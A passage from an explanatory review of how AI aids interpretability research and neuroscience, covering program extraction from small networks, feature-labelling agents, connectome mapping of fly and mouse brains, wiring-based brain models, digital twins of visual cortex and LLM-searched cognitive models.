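3. Record the memory's values over many inputs and look for a regular pattern that allows each value to stand for whole numbers or bits.
4. Tabulate how each memory state and input lead to the next state, then search for a short formula that reproduces the table. The formulas go into a Python program.

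Tegmark's plan worked from start to finish for one small task, adding binary numbers. The network's recorded states fell into four tight clusters, one for each combination of the current digit of the answer and the digit to carry. The extracted program adds column by column, the way children learn at school. The team also proved that the program works for all binary numbers, though people had to do part of the proof by hand.

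The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only example inputs and outputs, solved 30, but the method solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo failed. Michaud and colleagues had excluded tasks that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the method's 30 failures came from extraction.

The method failed on some networks because noise put a few wrong entries in the table. A person could probably have spotted the rule anyway, but the automatic search needed an exact match. The method failed on other networks because they didn't work in separate states. For example, the network that reported which number had appeared most often so far kept track with a quantity that varied continuously.

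The search also grows quickly with the number of bits, because the method interprets clusters by trying every way of assigning bit patterns to them. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four. A large language model represents each token with thousands of continuous numbers, so its states can't be listed in a comparable table. Michaud and colleagues suggest extending the method to continuous numbers and transformers, but faster computers alone would not make that possible.

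A program extracted from a network can be correct without explaining what the network does. For example, one network added up the last five numbers it had read. Without the simplification step, extraction produced a program full of constants such as 198 and 483, and its purpose was very hard to see. After simplification, the program stored five numbers and added them, so a reader could see what the network did.

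### How much research agents do on their own

Agents have made more progress with single features than with circuits. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that accepts a request such as "find features for Spanish". One agent looks for features that respond differently to Spanish than to other text. Another proposes several labels for a feature and tests each label on 12 prompts that should activate the feature if the label is right and 12 similar prompts that shouldn't. One feature's original label was about understanding technology and troubleshooting, but the tests showed that the feature responded to informal French on those subjects.

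A revised label beat the first attempt for about 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, and for 83% with Claude Sonnet 4, which was tested on only 60 features. This is useful progress in labeling features, but it doesn't show how they work together.

*Slaying the Hydra*, a circuit study from October 2026, is unusually clear about who did what. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra reformatted and debugged code and ran the experiments. People supplied the idea and the theory, designed the experiments, approved every run and interpreted the results. The models are newer than those in HyVE and may make fewer coding mistakes. But HyVE was also weak at designing tests that can expose a wrong explanation, and in this study people designed the tests.

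*Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, a research agenda by Barez published at Oxford in January 2026, is one of the most ambitious plans. It proposes a system for experts who know nothing about neural networks. For example, a doctor who doubts a model's diagnosis would ask the system why the model made it, and the system would explain in medical terms what happened inside the model. If the doctor objected, an agent would turn the objection into a hypothesis about the model's parts, locate the fault, compare several repairs, change the model permanently and check for side effects. Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch mistakes rather than whether users find them convincing.

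That is a good standard, but this is a proposal, and the agenda says the system isn't finished. It depends on solving the problems that HyVE and ADAG still have, since the agent would need to locate the right parts and predict what changing them will do. The corrections it is given could also be wrong. In one of the agenda's examples, a patient has a cough and is out of breath after a long flight, and the model diagnoses a lung infection. The agenda treats this as an overreaction and suggests that jet lag is more likely. But breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lung, which can kill. If a doctor made that correction and the agent carried it out perfectly, the model would become more dangerous for later patients.

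### What would settle it

A convincing test would use a large model and behaviours that nobody had explained. An outside group could draw a hundred behaviours at random from the model's ordinary use, so that the researchers couldn't pick the easy ones. For each behaviour, an AI agent would locate the circuit responsible and write a short program intended to compute the same thing. The group would then replace the circuit's activity with values calculated by the program, and run the model on new inputs, including rare cases and unfamiliar formats. If the model still behaved as before, including making the same mistakes, the program would be an accurate account of what the circuit does.

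A second agent should write programs for the same behaviours after seeing only inputs and outputs. Claude Code's results show how well an agent can do without examining the network, so the programs based on circuits would have to do clearly better than the second agent's, especially on the rare cases.

The group should also record the length of each program and how much work it took to write. If the hundredth circuit took much less work to explain than the first because the agent could reuse parts it had already explained, that would support the optimists' crossword comparison. If the programs stayed accurate only by growing almost as large as the circuits they replaced, the sceptics would be right about that model, even though an AI had written the programs.

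## Does a brain's wiring diagram show what it computes?

Without connection strengths, a map of the small exclusive-or network would look the same as a map of the version that detects whether at least one input is on. A connectome usually includes some clues about how cells affect each other. The number of synapses between two cells is a rough guide to how strongly one affects the other, and the cells' types often indicate whether the effect is excitatory or inhibitory. Neuroscientists have long argued about whether these clues are enough to work out what a circuit does. AI has helped them map whole insect brains, so they can now test this by comparing predictions based on the maps with recordings from living animals.

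### How researchers make a connectome

The work has four main steps:

1. *Imaging.* Researchers preserve the brain, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images to form a solid block.
2. *Tracing.* An AI system works out which parts of each image belong to the same cell and follows the cell from slice to slice.
3. *Finding synapses.* Other AI systems mark the synapses and identify which cell sends signals and which receives them.
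4. *Proofreading.* People look for the mistakes that the software made and correct them.

Tracing neurons used to be the main obstacle. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* quotes the biologist Gerry Rubin, who was a student at the laboratory that mapped the worm *C. elegans*. The lab bought a huge computer to do the tracing, but after about two years the researchers realised it wasn't nearly powerful enough. They printed the images and traced the neurons with coloured markers instead, and the whole map took 16 years.

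People still did most of this work by hand when Google researchers described a new tracing method in *Flood-Filling Networks* (2016). A flood-filling network receives a small block of the image and a mask marking the part of one cell that it has traced so far. It extends the mask to neighbouring points that belong to the same cell, then moves along and repeats, much as the fill tool in a paint program spreads colour up to an outline. Google published a fuller version in 2018. In the usual alternative, a network marked the boundaries between cells and a separate algorithm grouped the points inside them. *Convolutional nets for reconstructing neural circuits from brain images* (2019) cites the lack of a second algorithm as an advantage of flood filling, but notes that the method beat a boundary detector on one standard test and only matched the alternatives on another.

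All these systems make two kinds of mistake. A split error cuts one cell into two, and a merge error joins parts of different cells. PATHFINDER, which Google and its partners introduced in 2025, is designed to reduce both. It produces fragments of cells, tests different ways of joining them and checks whether each resulting shape is plausible for a neuron. In mouse cortex, it made about a tenth as many errors as earlier methods when tracing axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's output. Its developers estimate that people could proofread a whole mouse brain up to 84 times faster than previously estimated.

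AI has made the first attempt at tracing neurons quick, but checking the result is still slow. *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping* (Januszewski and Rieger, 2026) calls proofreading the most time-consuming step and a key obstacle to larger maps. The synapses need checking too. With the tool described in *SynAnno* (Lauenburg, Troidl and colleagues, 2025), a person looks through a grid of detected synapses, sorts the errors by type, and then repairs the outlines or marks the sending and receiving sides. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adds that the work of proofreading makes it hard to map several brains and compare them. Without such comparisons, nobody can tell which details of a map are typical of the species and which are particular to one animal.

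### The maps so far, and the cost of a mouse brain

The adult fly map of 2024 comes from the FlyWire project (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024, *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*). The mouse map comes from the MICrONS project (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025, *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*). Two maps published in 2026 add the nerve cord, the fly's version of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* reports on the June map, and WebWire's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* reports on the September map.

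| Map | Published | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 1986 | 302 | several thousand |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | 3,016 | 548,000 |
| Adult female fly, brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | 139,255 | over 50 million |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ (MICrONS) | 2025 | about 60,000 excitatory | about 500 million |
| Adult female fly, brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | about 160,000 | – |
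| Adult male fly, brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | about 166,700 | over 300 million |

The synapse counts for the two adult fly brains aren't directly comparable. One release site in a fly usually faces several receiving cells, and projects count these contacts in different ways.

Mapping the male fly's brain took about four years, according to The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain*, and the researchers used the proofreaders' corrections to improve the AI as they went. A mouse brain is about a thousand times larger. Januszewski and Rieger trained PATHFINDER partly on artificial neuron shapes, which reduced its errors on mouse axons by 4.4%. They calculate that this would save 157 years of one person's proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If the work is proportional to the number of errors, we estimate that proofreading the whole brain would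 take about 157 ÷ 0.044, or nearly 3,600, years of one person's work. At an assumed $100,000 per year, proofreading alone would cost about $360 million.

This is much less than the 16,000 years that the fly brain's rate of correction would imply. The figure is still rough, because it is extrapolated from a small piece of cortex and other regions may be harder to trace. A human brain is about a thousand times larger.

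### One diagram, two behaviours

A count of synapses may not be enough to show what a circuit computes. For example, a neuron might have ten synapses onto itself. Its activity at each step would be its previous activity multiplied by the total feedback, which is ten times the strength of one synapse. If each synapse has a strength of 0.05, the feedback is 0.5 and the activity halves at each step. If each has a strength of 0.15, the feedback is 1.5 and the activity grows by half at each step.

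| Step | Activity with feedback 0.5 | Activity with feedback 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 3.375 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 5.0625 |

One neuron falls silent after a brief input, and the other fires faster and faster until it reaches its maximum rate. The wiring diagram shows ten synapses in both cases.

Extra information can make up for what the diagram lacks. If we knew that this neuron's function was to hold its activity steady, as a simple memory might, we could work out that the feedback must be 1 and the strength of each synapse 0.1. Or we could record the neuron's activity. If it fell from 1 to 0.5 in one step, the strength of each synapse would have to be 0.05. Researchers have tried both approaches on much larger networks.

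### Adding the task: motion vision in the fly

The best evidence that wiring can reveal function comes from the part of the fly's brain that detects visual motion. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network in which each neuron stands for a real one. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The team pieced together the wiring from detailed maps of small regions and repeated the pattern across the visual field, since the fly's visual system has an almost perfectly repeating structure.

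The team didn't know the strengths of the connections, so they assumed that cells of the same type behave alike. In the model, ten synapses between two cells are exactly twice as strong as five synapses between another pair of the same two types. This assumption left 734 numbers to find instead of more than a million. The team took the sign of each connection from measurements of which chemicals the cells release and which receptors they have.

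To find the 734 numbers, the team trained the network to detect motion in video clips. A small second network, the decoder, had to estimate the direction and speed of movement from the model neurons' activity at a single instant. Detecting motion requires comparing the present with the past, which the decoder couldn't do alone, so the model of the fly's circuit had to do it. The team used no recordings of neural activity in training. They trained 50 versions of the network and compared the ten that performed best with the results of 26 published studies.

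Some visual neurons in the fly respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experiments had established this preference for 32 of the cell types in the model, and the typical prediction of the ten networks was right for all 32. The best network got 30 right. The networks also correctly predicted that T4 cells detect moving bright edges, that T5 cells detect moving dark edges, and that the cells that feed into them don't detect motion.

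Lappalainen and colleagues then removed one kind of information at a time to see what the predictions depended on. With the full wiring but random values for the 734 numbers, the model still predicted preferences for light and dark well but motion detection poorly. With training but only a coarse map of which cell types connect to which, its predictions were poor. Predicting preferences for light and dark also depended on knowing the signs of the connections, which came from chemistry rather than the wiring. The model's success therefore required a detailed map, a known task and some biological information beyond the wiring.

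The result is also limited because the team chose a circuit whose job neuroscientists already knew. For most of the brain, nobody could say as confidently what to train the model to do.

The wiring and the task together also didn't always determine what a cell does. In the fly, the cells called T4c detect upward motion. Among the 50 trained networks, one group predicted this correctly, another predicted that T4c cells detect downward motion, and a third predicted no preferred direction. Their average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357 respectively. The upward group beat the downward group by less than 0.4%, which is a small margin for choosing between predictions about an unstudied circuit. However, measuring the preferred direction of T4c cells would be enough to identify the right group, and the networks in that group also correctly predict the behaviour of two other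 cell types that feed into T4c.

Circuits may also differ in how much their wiring reveals. The same team tested this on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They copied each network's connections but not their strengths, trained the copy on the same task and compared the activity of matching neurons. The correlation was 0.85 when each neuron had 10% of its possible connections, but only 0.38 when each had 80%. When the copies also received rough estimates of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the connections were. Brains are sparsely connected, which is encouraging, but they are also full of loops like the one in the worked example, and the test networks passed signals in one direction only.

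### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated almost the whole FlyWire brain without training the model. Each of the 127,400 model neurons adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of a connection, and the chemical that the sending neuron is predicted to release determines whether the connection excites or inhibits. The team took most other values from earlier research and left one adjustable number, the effect of a single synapse.

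A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. When the team activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the simulation, the signal reached a motor neuron called MN9, which lifts part of the proboscis. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs after the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths. The path from sugar to movement evidently depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just on the overall mixture of strong and weak connections.

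The team then tested the simulation against living flies. They used optogenetics to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and checked whether the proboscis lifted.

| | Proboscis lifted | Proboscis didn't lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted that it would lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted that it wouldn't | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 types (95%), but always predicting no movement would have been right for 92 (87%). The model's predictions of movement are much stronger evidence, since ten of the eleven were correct and only 14 of the 106 types caused movement. The result depends somewhat on how strongly the team activated the model neurons. At 200 spikes per second instead of 50, the model wrongly predicted movement for five more types.

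Some of the model's failures have likely explanations. Its neurons are silent unless something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. This may be why the model missed the contribution of a cell type called Phantom, which appears to work by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The model also missed the contribution of a cell type called Usnea. When the team disrupted a gene that cells need to make *neuropeptides*, small signalling molecules, the flies behaved as if Usnea had been silenced. Usnea may therefore rely on these molecules, which the simulation leaves out.

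Shiu and colleagues used their large model to make a relatively easy prediction, which was whether activity would reach one motor neuron. They warn that the predicted firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. A wiring diagram can show which routes a signal could take without showing how much of the signal arrives.

### Signals that bypass the wiring

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues at Princeton measured how much of a signal passes from one neuron to another in *C. elegans*, the animal whose wiring has been known the longest. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time while recording the others. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment using the connectome, estimating from gene expression whether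 each connection excites or inhibits and making standard assumptions about how the neurons behave.

Directly connected neurons were more likely to affect each other, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger actual responses. But overall, the simulation predicted the sizes of the responses less accurately than using the average response for every pair would have, scoring below 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Some directly connected pairs showed no detectable effect, and some pairs with no strong path between them showed large effects.

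Wrong strengths were only part of the problem. When Randi and colleagues chose the signs and strengths that best fitted their measurements, without adding connections, agreement improved but was still poor. In the worked example, this would mean that no strength for the ten synapses gave the right answer.

The researchers suspected that neurons were also signalling through molecules, such as neuropeptides, that spread through the surrounding tissue and can reach cells that have no synapse with the sender. To check, they repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms in which this kind of signalling is defective. The wiring predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms, though still not well. One neuron, RID, has only a few weak outgoing connections, but activating it in normal worms strongly affected several cells that the simulation had predicted would not respond.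 In the mutants, these responses were weak or missing. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through such molecules, some of them in less than a second.

The experiment has weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes needed for the recordings had made them much less active than normal. Some of the disagreement could come from wrong assumptions in the simulation about timing or nonlinear effects. Molecules can spread quickly across a worm's head because it is tiny, so this kind of signalling may be slower or weaker in a large brain.

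Predictions from wiring did better in the fly studies than in the worm study, but nobody has tested the same prediction in both animals, so we can't yet say how much of the difference comes from the biology. In flies, Lappalainen and colleagues predicted which stimuli cells prefer, and Shiu and colleagues predicted whether a muscle would move. In worms, Randi and colleagues tried to predict the size of the response for thousands of pairs of neurons, which is much harder, and they had no task with which to adjust the unknown numbers. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* describes a later worm model that keeps the wiring fixed but fits the signs and strengths of the connections to recordings. It reproduces the switching between forward and backward movement, which suggests that wiring can be more useful for a small circuit with one known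 behaviour than for the whole head.

### How much recording the wiring needs

If wiring isn't enough by itself, how much work it takes to understand a brain depends on how many neurons researchers also have to record. *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) studied this with pairs of artificial networks. In each pair, a "teacher" network stands in for a brain, and a "student" network has the same connections but lacks the properties of the teacher's individual neurons, such as how strongly each responds to its total input. The researchers trained the student to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and then checked its predictions for the rest. They based two of the teachers on real fly wiring, one from the circuit that controls a larva's movements and one from the system that tracks which way an adult fly is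 facing.

With the wiring and recordings from a small number of neurons, the student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, but it failed without the wiring. The number of recorded neurons it needed depended on how many dimensions the activity had, not on the size of the network. The simulated network of 5,000 neurons, whose activity had six dimensions, should therefore need no more recordings than a much smaller network with six-dimensional activity. The theory can also estimate which neurons would be most informative to record.

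This is encouraging for studying a mouse brain in the same way, since researchers will never record all 70 million of its neurons at once. But it depends on the student having the right form. Teacher and student follow the same equations, and no signals in the teacher bypass the wiring. In the worm, some signals do bypass it, and Randi and colleagues couldn't fit their measurements well even with thousands of pairs to learn from. Activity in a whole mouse brain during varied behaviour may also have far more dimensions than the activity behind a fly's sense of direction.

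*In Silico* (2021) warns that a complete mouse connectome may be of limited use without information about the cells' electrical properties, the direct electrical connections between them, and the chemicals that change how circuits work. MICrONS reduced the problem by recording more than 70,000 neurons in a mouse's cortex while the animal watched videos, and only then slicing up that part of its brain. Researchers can therefore check predictions from the wiring against the same animal's activity. They have also used the recordings to build digital twins, which don't need the wiring.

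*Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces* tried to predict which cortical neurons have similar activity. A simple model using the full wiring accounted for 56% of the variation in similarity. The same sort of model accounted for 68% when it used a simplified map that kept only the broad pattern of which neurons have similar connections. If this result holds up, much of the fine detail that proofreaders work hard to correct may not matter for such predictions. But two neurons can be active at the same times and do different things with their input, so predicting similarity falls far short of explaining what the cortex computes.

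### Predicting an unknown function

The fairest test would use a circuit whose function nobody knows. Researchers would record most of its neurons in a living animal, then map the wiring of the same tissue, and keep the recordings secret. Modelling teams would receive the wiring map and write down what they think the circuit does, how each neuron will respond to new stimuli, and what will happen if that neuron is silenced. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* likewise argues that learning the causal effects of neurons on each other requires both a map and experiments that disturb the neurons' activity.

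The teams would then receive recordings from ten neurons, then a hundred, and revise their predictions each time. Other teams would do the same with a scrambled map that kept the total number of synapses between each pair of cell types but changed which individual cells they joined. If predictions from the real map were accurate before any recordings, and clearly better than those from the scrambled map, the wiring would have revealed the function. If they became accurate only after recordings from a few neurons, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding in artificial networks would also hold in a real brain. If they stayed poor even with recordings from many neurons, researchers would need to map chemical signals before spending hundreds of millions of dollars on mapping a mouse brain's wiring.

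Some existing predictions could serve as a small version of this test. Seung (2024) used the fly's wiring to predict that six types of visual cell belong to a circuit for recognising shapes and respond to the orientation of what the fly sees. Lappalainen and colleagues predicted that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion through a pathway separate from the well-known one. The groups published these predictions before anyone had established what the cells do, so recordings could prove them wrong.

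## Does an accurate model of a brain explain it?

Neuroscientists can also predict what a neuron will do without knowing its wiring. They record the neuron while an animal looks at many pictures or videos, then train an artificial network to predict the responses. The result is a *digital twin*, a model of the recorded neurons that researchers can experiment on instead of the real neurons. The best twins of the mouse visual cortex are now accurate enough for some of these experiments. But a twin is also a large trained network, so someone who has one may not understand the brain any better.

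### How researchers build and score a twin

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, describe one of the most advanced twins. The basic method has four steps:

1. *Record.* A mouse on a treadmill, with its head fixed in place, watches videos for about an hour. A microscope records thousands of neurons in its visual cortex, and other instruments track its eye movements, pupil size and running speed.
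2. *Train.* A network receives the video and the measurements of the mouse's behaviour. Gradient descent adjusts the network to predict each neuron's activity from moment to moment.
3. *Test.* The researchers compare the network's predictions with the neurons' responses to videos they left out of the training.
4. *Experiment.* They show the network new stimuli, including far more than a mouse could sit through.

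Most of the network is a *core* that turns the video into features. A small *readout* for each neuron then predicts that neuron's activity as a weighted sum of the features at one place in the mouse's view.

A neuron responds somewhat differently each time the animal sees the same clip, so even a perfect model's predictions could not reach a correlation of 1 with the recordings. Researchers therefore estimate the correlation a perfect model could reach and divide the actual correlation by it. If a twin's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with the recordings, and a perfect model's could reach 0.8, the twin scores 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75. Squaring that score shows that the twin accounts for about 56% of the variance that any model could predict.

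The score depends on the estimated limit. If the limit were really 0.9, the same twin would score only 0.67. The correction can also treat real brain activity as noise. If a neuron's response changes because the mouse has become thirsty, and nothing in the twin's input reflects thirst, even a twin with a perfect score would not predict the change.

### Images designed to drive neurons

Researchers can also use a twin to design a picture that should excite a chosen neuron as much as possible. They start with any image and repeatedly change its pixels slightly in whatever direction raises the predicted response. Training a network uses the same procedure but changes the weights instead of the picture. The researchers then show the finished picture to the animal.

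In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and colleagues used predictive models to design pictures that made chosen neurons in mice respond very strongly. According to Medical Xpress (2019), the best pictures for some of these neurons contained checkerboards or sharp corners, whereas textbooks describe neurons at this early stage of vision as detectors of simple edges.

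In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) studied V4, a later visual area, in monkeys. They took a network trained to recognise objects, fitted its internal activity to recordings from V4, and used it to synthesise pictures. Some of these pictures pushed a recording site's activity beyond the level that natural images produced. They also had some success at controlling many sites independently, though they say the method isn't yet perfect. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?* (2024), which reuses the recordings, notes that they were unusually reliable because the monkeys saw each picture 31–51 times.

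Designed pictures are a harder test than unseen photographs. In photographs, features such as fur and rounded outlines usually occur together, so a network could predict responses while relying on the wrong one. A designed picture can separate these features, making such a network more likely to fail.

Passing the test doesn't require anyone to know why a picture works. In Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, one of the researchers from the monkey study applies the pragmatic view to brains: "Whether you understand how the model works or not, it's already useful."

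### A twin that transfers to new mice

Wang and colleagues wanted a twin that would work for stimuli unlike its training videos and for animals from which they had little data. They trained one core on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice, covering about 66,000 neurons. Then they froze the core and fitted only the remaining parts to each new mouse.

These twins scored above 0.65 on unseen videos after training on less than 30 minutes of video from a new mouse, while twins trained from scratch on one mouse needed more than an hour. The shared core also helped with five kinds of stimulus absent from all the training: still photographs, drifting patches of stripes, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots. The twins scored above 0.55 on the stripes after only 16 minutes of ordinary video from the new mouse.

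The team then gave the living neurons and their counterparts in the twin the same standard tests. For the 11% of neurons with the strongest preference for lines at a certain angle, the preferred angles of neuron and counterpart typically differed by only 4°. For a larger group (43% of all neurons) that included weaker preferences, the typical difference was 7°.

Twins are especially useful when the animal is no longer available. Mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex destroyed the tissue, but the researchers can still test the twin of its neurons. The weights in a neuron's readout also carry some information about its anatomy. A simple classifier using only these weights picked the right cell type out of 11 for 32% of neurons, against 9% by chance. Wang and colleagues caution that their twin covers only parts of the visual system, in mice passively watching a screen.

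More recent studies have used twins to find patterns that people can describe. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026) examined how much the picture that most strongly excites a neuron can change before the neuron stops responding. For some neurons, one part of the picture has to stay the same while another can vary widely. In one analysis, the researchers filled part of a neuron's picture with 10,000 pieces of photographs, one at a time, and calculated the neuron's response to each. They also tested designed pictures in living mice, so the evidence doesn't come only from the twin.

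By contrast, *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (2026) acknowledges that its conclusions depend heavily on digital twins. Its method can screen over a million images per neuron for features that excite or suppress it. The researchers checked their results in more than one model, which is reassuring, but models can make the same mistake, particularly if they were trained on the same recordings.

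### A second network that nobody understands

The main objection to digital twins is that they replace one network that nobody understands with another. Lillicrap and Kording's point that a network's training is much shorter to describe than the trained network applies here too. Wang and colleagues can explain how they trained the core, but not what each of its features contributes.

One reply is that the twin is much easier to study than a brain. The same input always produces the same output, and researchers can run the twin as long as they like and change any number inside it. Andreas Tolias, who led the 2019 mouse study, told ScienceBlog that such an "avatar" allows essentially unlimited experiments, whose results researchers can then check in real brains. Optimists can add that every AI tool for labelling units, tracing circuits or extracting programs from artificial networks should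 also work on a twin.

But findings from those tools may be true only of the twin. In Wang and colleagues' design, the twin predicts each neuron's activity from the video and the mouse's behaviour, not from the activity of other neurons, so setting one neuron's activity to zero doesn't change the others. In a brain, silencing a cell can affect every cell it sends signals to. Lappalainen and colleagues' fly model does predict what silencing a neuron would do, because its model neurons are connected like their real counterparts.

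Even a simple number inside a twin can be hard to interpret. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (2025) compares two estimates of where in a mouse's field of view a neuron responds most. The positions stored in the twin's readouts tended to be closer to the centre of the screen than positions measured by the traditional method. The difference could be a quirk of the twin's design, or the twin could be more realistic, since the traditional method assumes that neurons add up light linearly. When the researchers applied the traditional method to the twin's responses, the results closely matched those from the living neurons. The twin therefore behaved like the neurons in this test, but the match didn't settle what its stored positions meant.

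A digital twin is good evidence about what neurons respond to, especially when researchers confirm its predictions in an animal, but much weaker evidence about how the neurons produce those responses.

### Different mechanisms, similar scores

In 2022 Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues made a related objection to using image networks as models of human vision. In photographs, an elephant's shape nearly always comes with an elephant's skin. A network that responds to skin texture could therefore predict the activity of a brain area that responds to shape. Its high prediction score would then show only that shape and texture go together in the test pictures. Bowers and colleagues argued for experiments that vary one property at a time, such as giving an elephant's shape the texture of a cat.

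In studies of language, how well a model appears to match the brain can depend heavily on the test. According to The Transmitter, Evelina Fedorenko and Eghbal Hosseini at MIT looked for sentences that different language models represent differently. They found many, but none of the models matched people's brain responses to them. The models did match the brain data on sentences where they agreed with one another. A test made up mostly of sentences on which the models agree would give several of them good scores and hide their shared failure on the rest.

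Despite this objection, testing a model's predictions is useful, because a model that predicts badly is missing something and can be ruled out. To choose among the remaining models, researchers need stimuli for which the models predict different responses.

### Searching for readable programs

Another approach is to have AI write a short theory instead of training a network that someone must interpret later. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues tried this in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025). They used bandit tasks, in which a person or animal repeatedly chooses between options with changing rewards. Psychologists have built models of these choices by hand for decades.

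Their system starts with a simple program that predicts the next choice from earlier choices and rewards. A language model rewrites the program, and the system fits its parameters, such as learning speed, to each individual. The system then scores the program on choices not used in the fitting. It keeps the better programs, and the language model rewrites those. The resulting programs predicted the choices of people, rats and fruit flies better than the best hand-made model for each species.

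Reports differ on how well these programs performed compared with neural networks. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the work on rats, found that a simple neural network still did significantly better. A thread announcing the full study, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?* (2025), described the programs as "on par" with a neural network. But many of the same researchers later wrote that such searches had not yet matched neural networks.

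They made that remark in a follow-up study, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), which uses a stronger search and adds a monkey task and a second rat task. The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a program assigned to the choices actually made. For example, if a program assigned two choices probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.6. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the best-fitting programs scored than the other models.

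| Task | Against hand-made model | Against neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four keys | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports | +0.50 | no clear difference |
| Flies, two odours | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys, three pictures | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | +1.4 | +0.17 |

Overall, the programs predicted about as well as the neural networks. Their large advantage on the monkey task is less impressive than it looks, because the network did worse there than even the hand-made model, probably because it had too little data.

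However, the best-fitting programs were long, repetitive and hard to follow. Kasenberg and colleagues ran a second search for simpler programs that kept a set share of the best program's improvement over the hand-made model. For example, if the hand-made model scored 0.60 and the best program 0.64, a simpler program required to keep half the improvement had to score at least 0.62. They measured complexity with a formula that counts a program's variables and operations to estimate how much effort a programmer would need to understand it.

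| Improvement the program had to keep | Estimated effort to understand, compared with best-fitting program | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | Often impossible to understand fully |
| 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 9.8% | Easy to understand |

This is unusually direct evidence on the dispute between optimists and sceptics. A one-page program captures half of the improvement. Capturing the last part takes code that even specialists struggle to follow, even though the tasks are very simple, with two to four options. However, the search may have missed shorter programs that predict just as well.

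### What the programs predicted

The readable programs also suggested new ideas about learning. In the task for people, each key press earned between 1 and 100 points. Suppose someone presses key A twice and gets 80 points, then 30. In a standard model, the person's estimate of A's value might start at 50 and move halfway towards each reward, first to 65 and then to 47.5. If the first reward had been 20, the estimate would have ended at 32.5. In this model, a high earlier reward therefore makes the person more likely to press A again.

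In the programs the search found, the latest reward replaces the old estimate. A's value is 30 whether the earlier reward was 80 or 20. But the values of the other keys drift towards the average of recent rewards, which is higher if the earlier reward was 80. A high earlier reward therefore makes the person more likely to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this surprising pattern in the data and found it.

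A program fitted to data is likely to reflect patterns in that data, so this is weaker evidence than a correct prediction about a new experiment. But it does show that a readable model can help people see a pattern in the data that a neural network could have reproduced without anyone noticing.

The researchers warn that the programs may not match the brain's real mechanisms. The language model may also be biased towards familiar theories. In the early work on rats, the search found better programs when the prompt described the data and suggested a standard theory of learning. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers have relied too much on how well a program fits the data, and adds checks of its structure. One checks whether the data can determine each of the program's adjustable numbers. For example,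 if a program uses only the product of a learning rate and a sensitivity to reward, 0.2 × 5 and 0.5 × 2 give identical predictions, so we can't learn anything about the person from either number alone.

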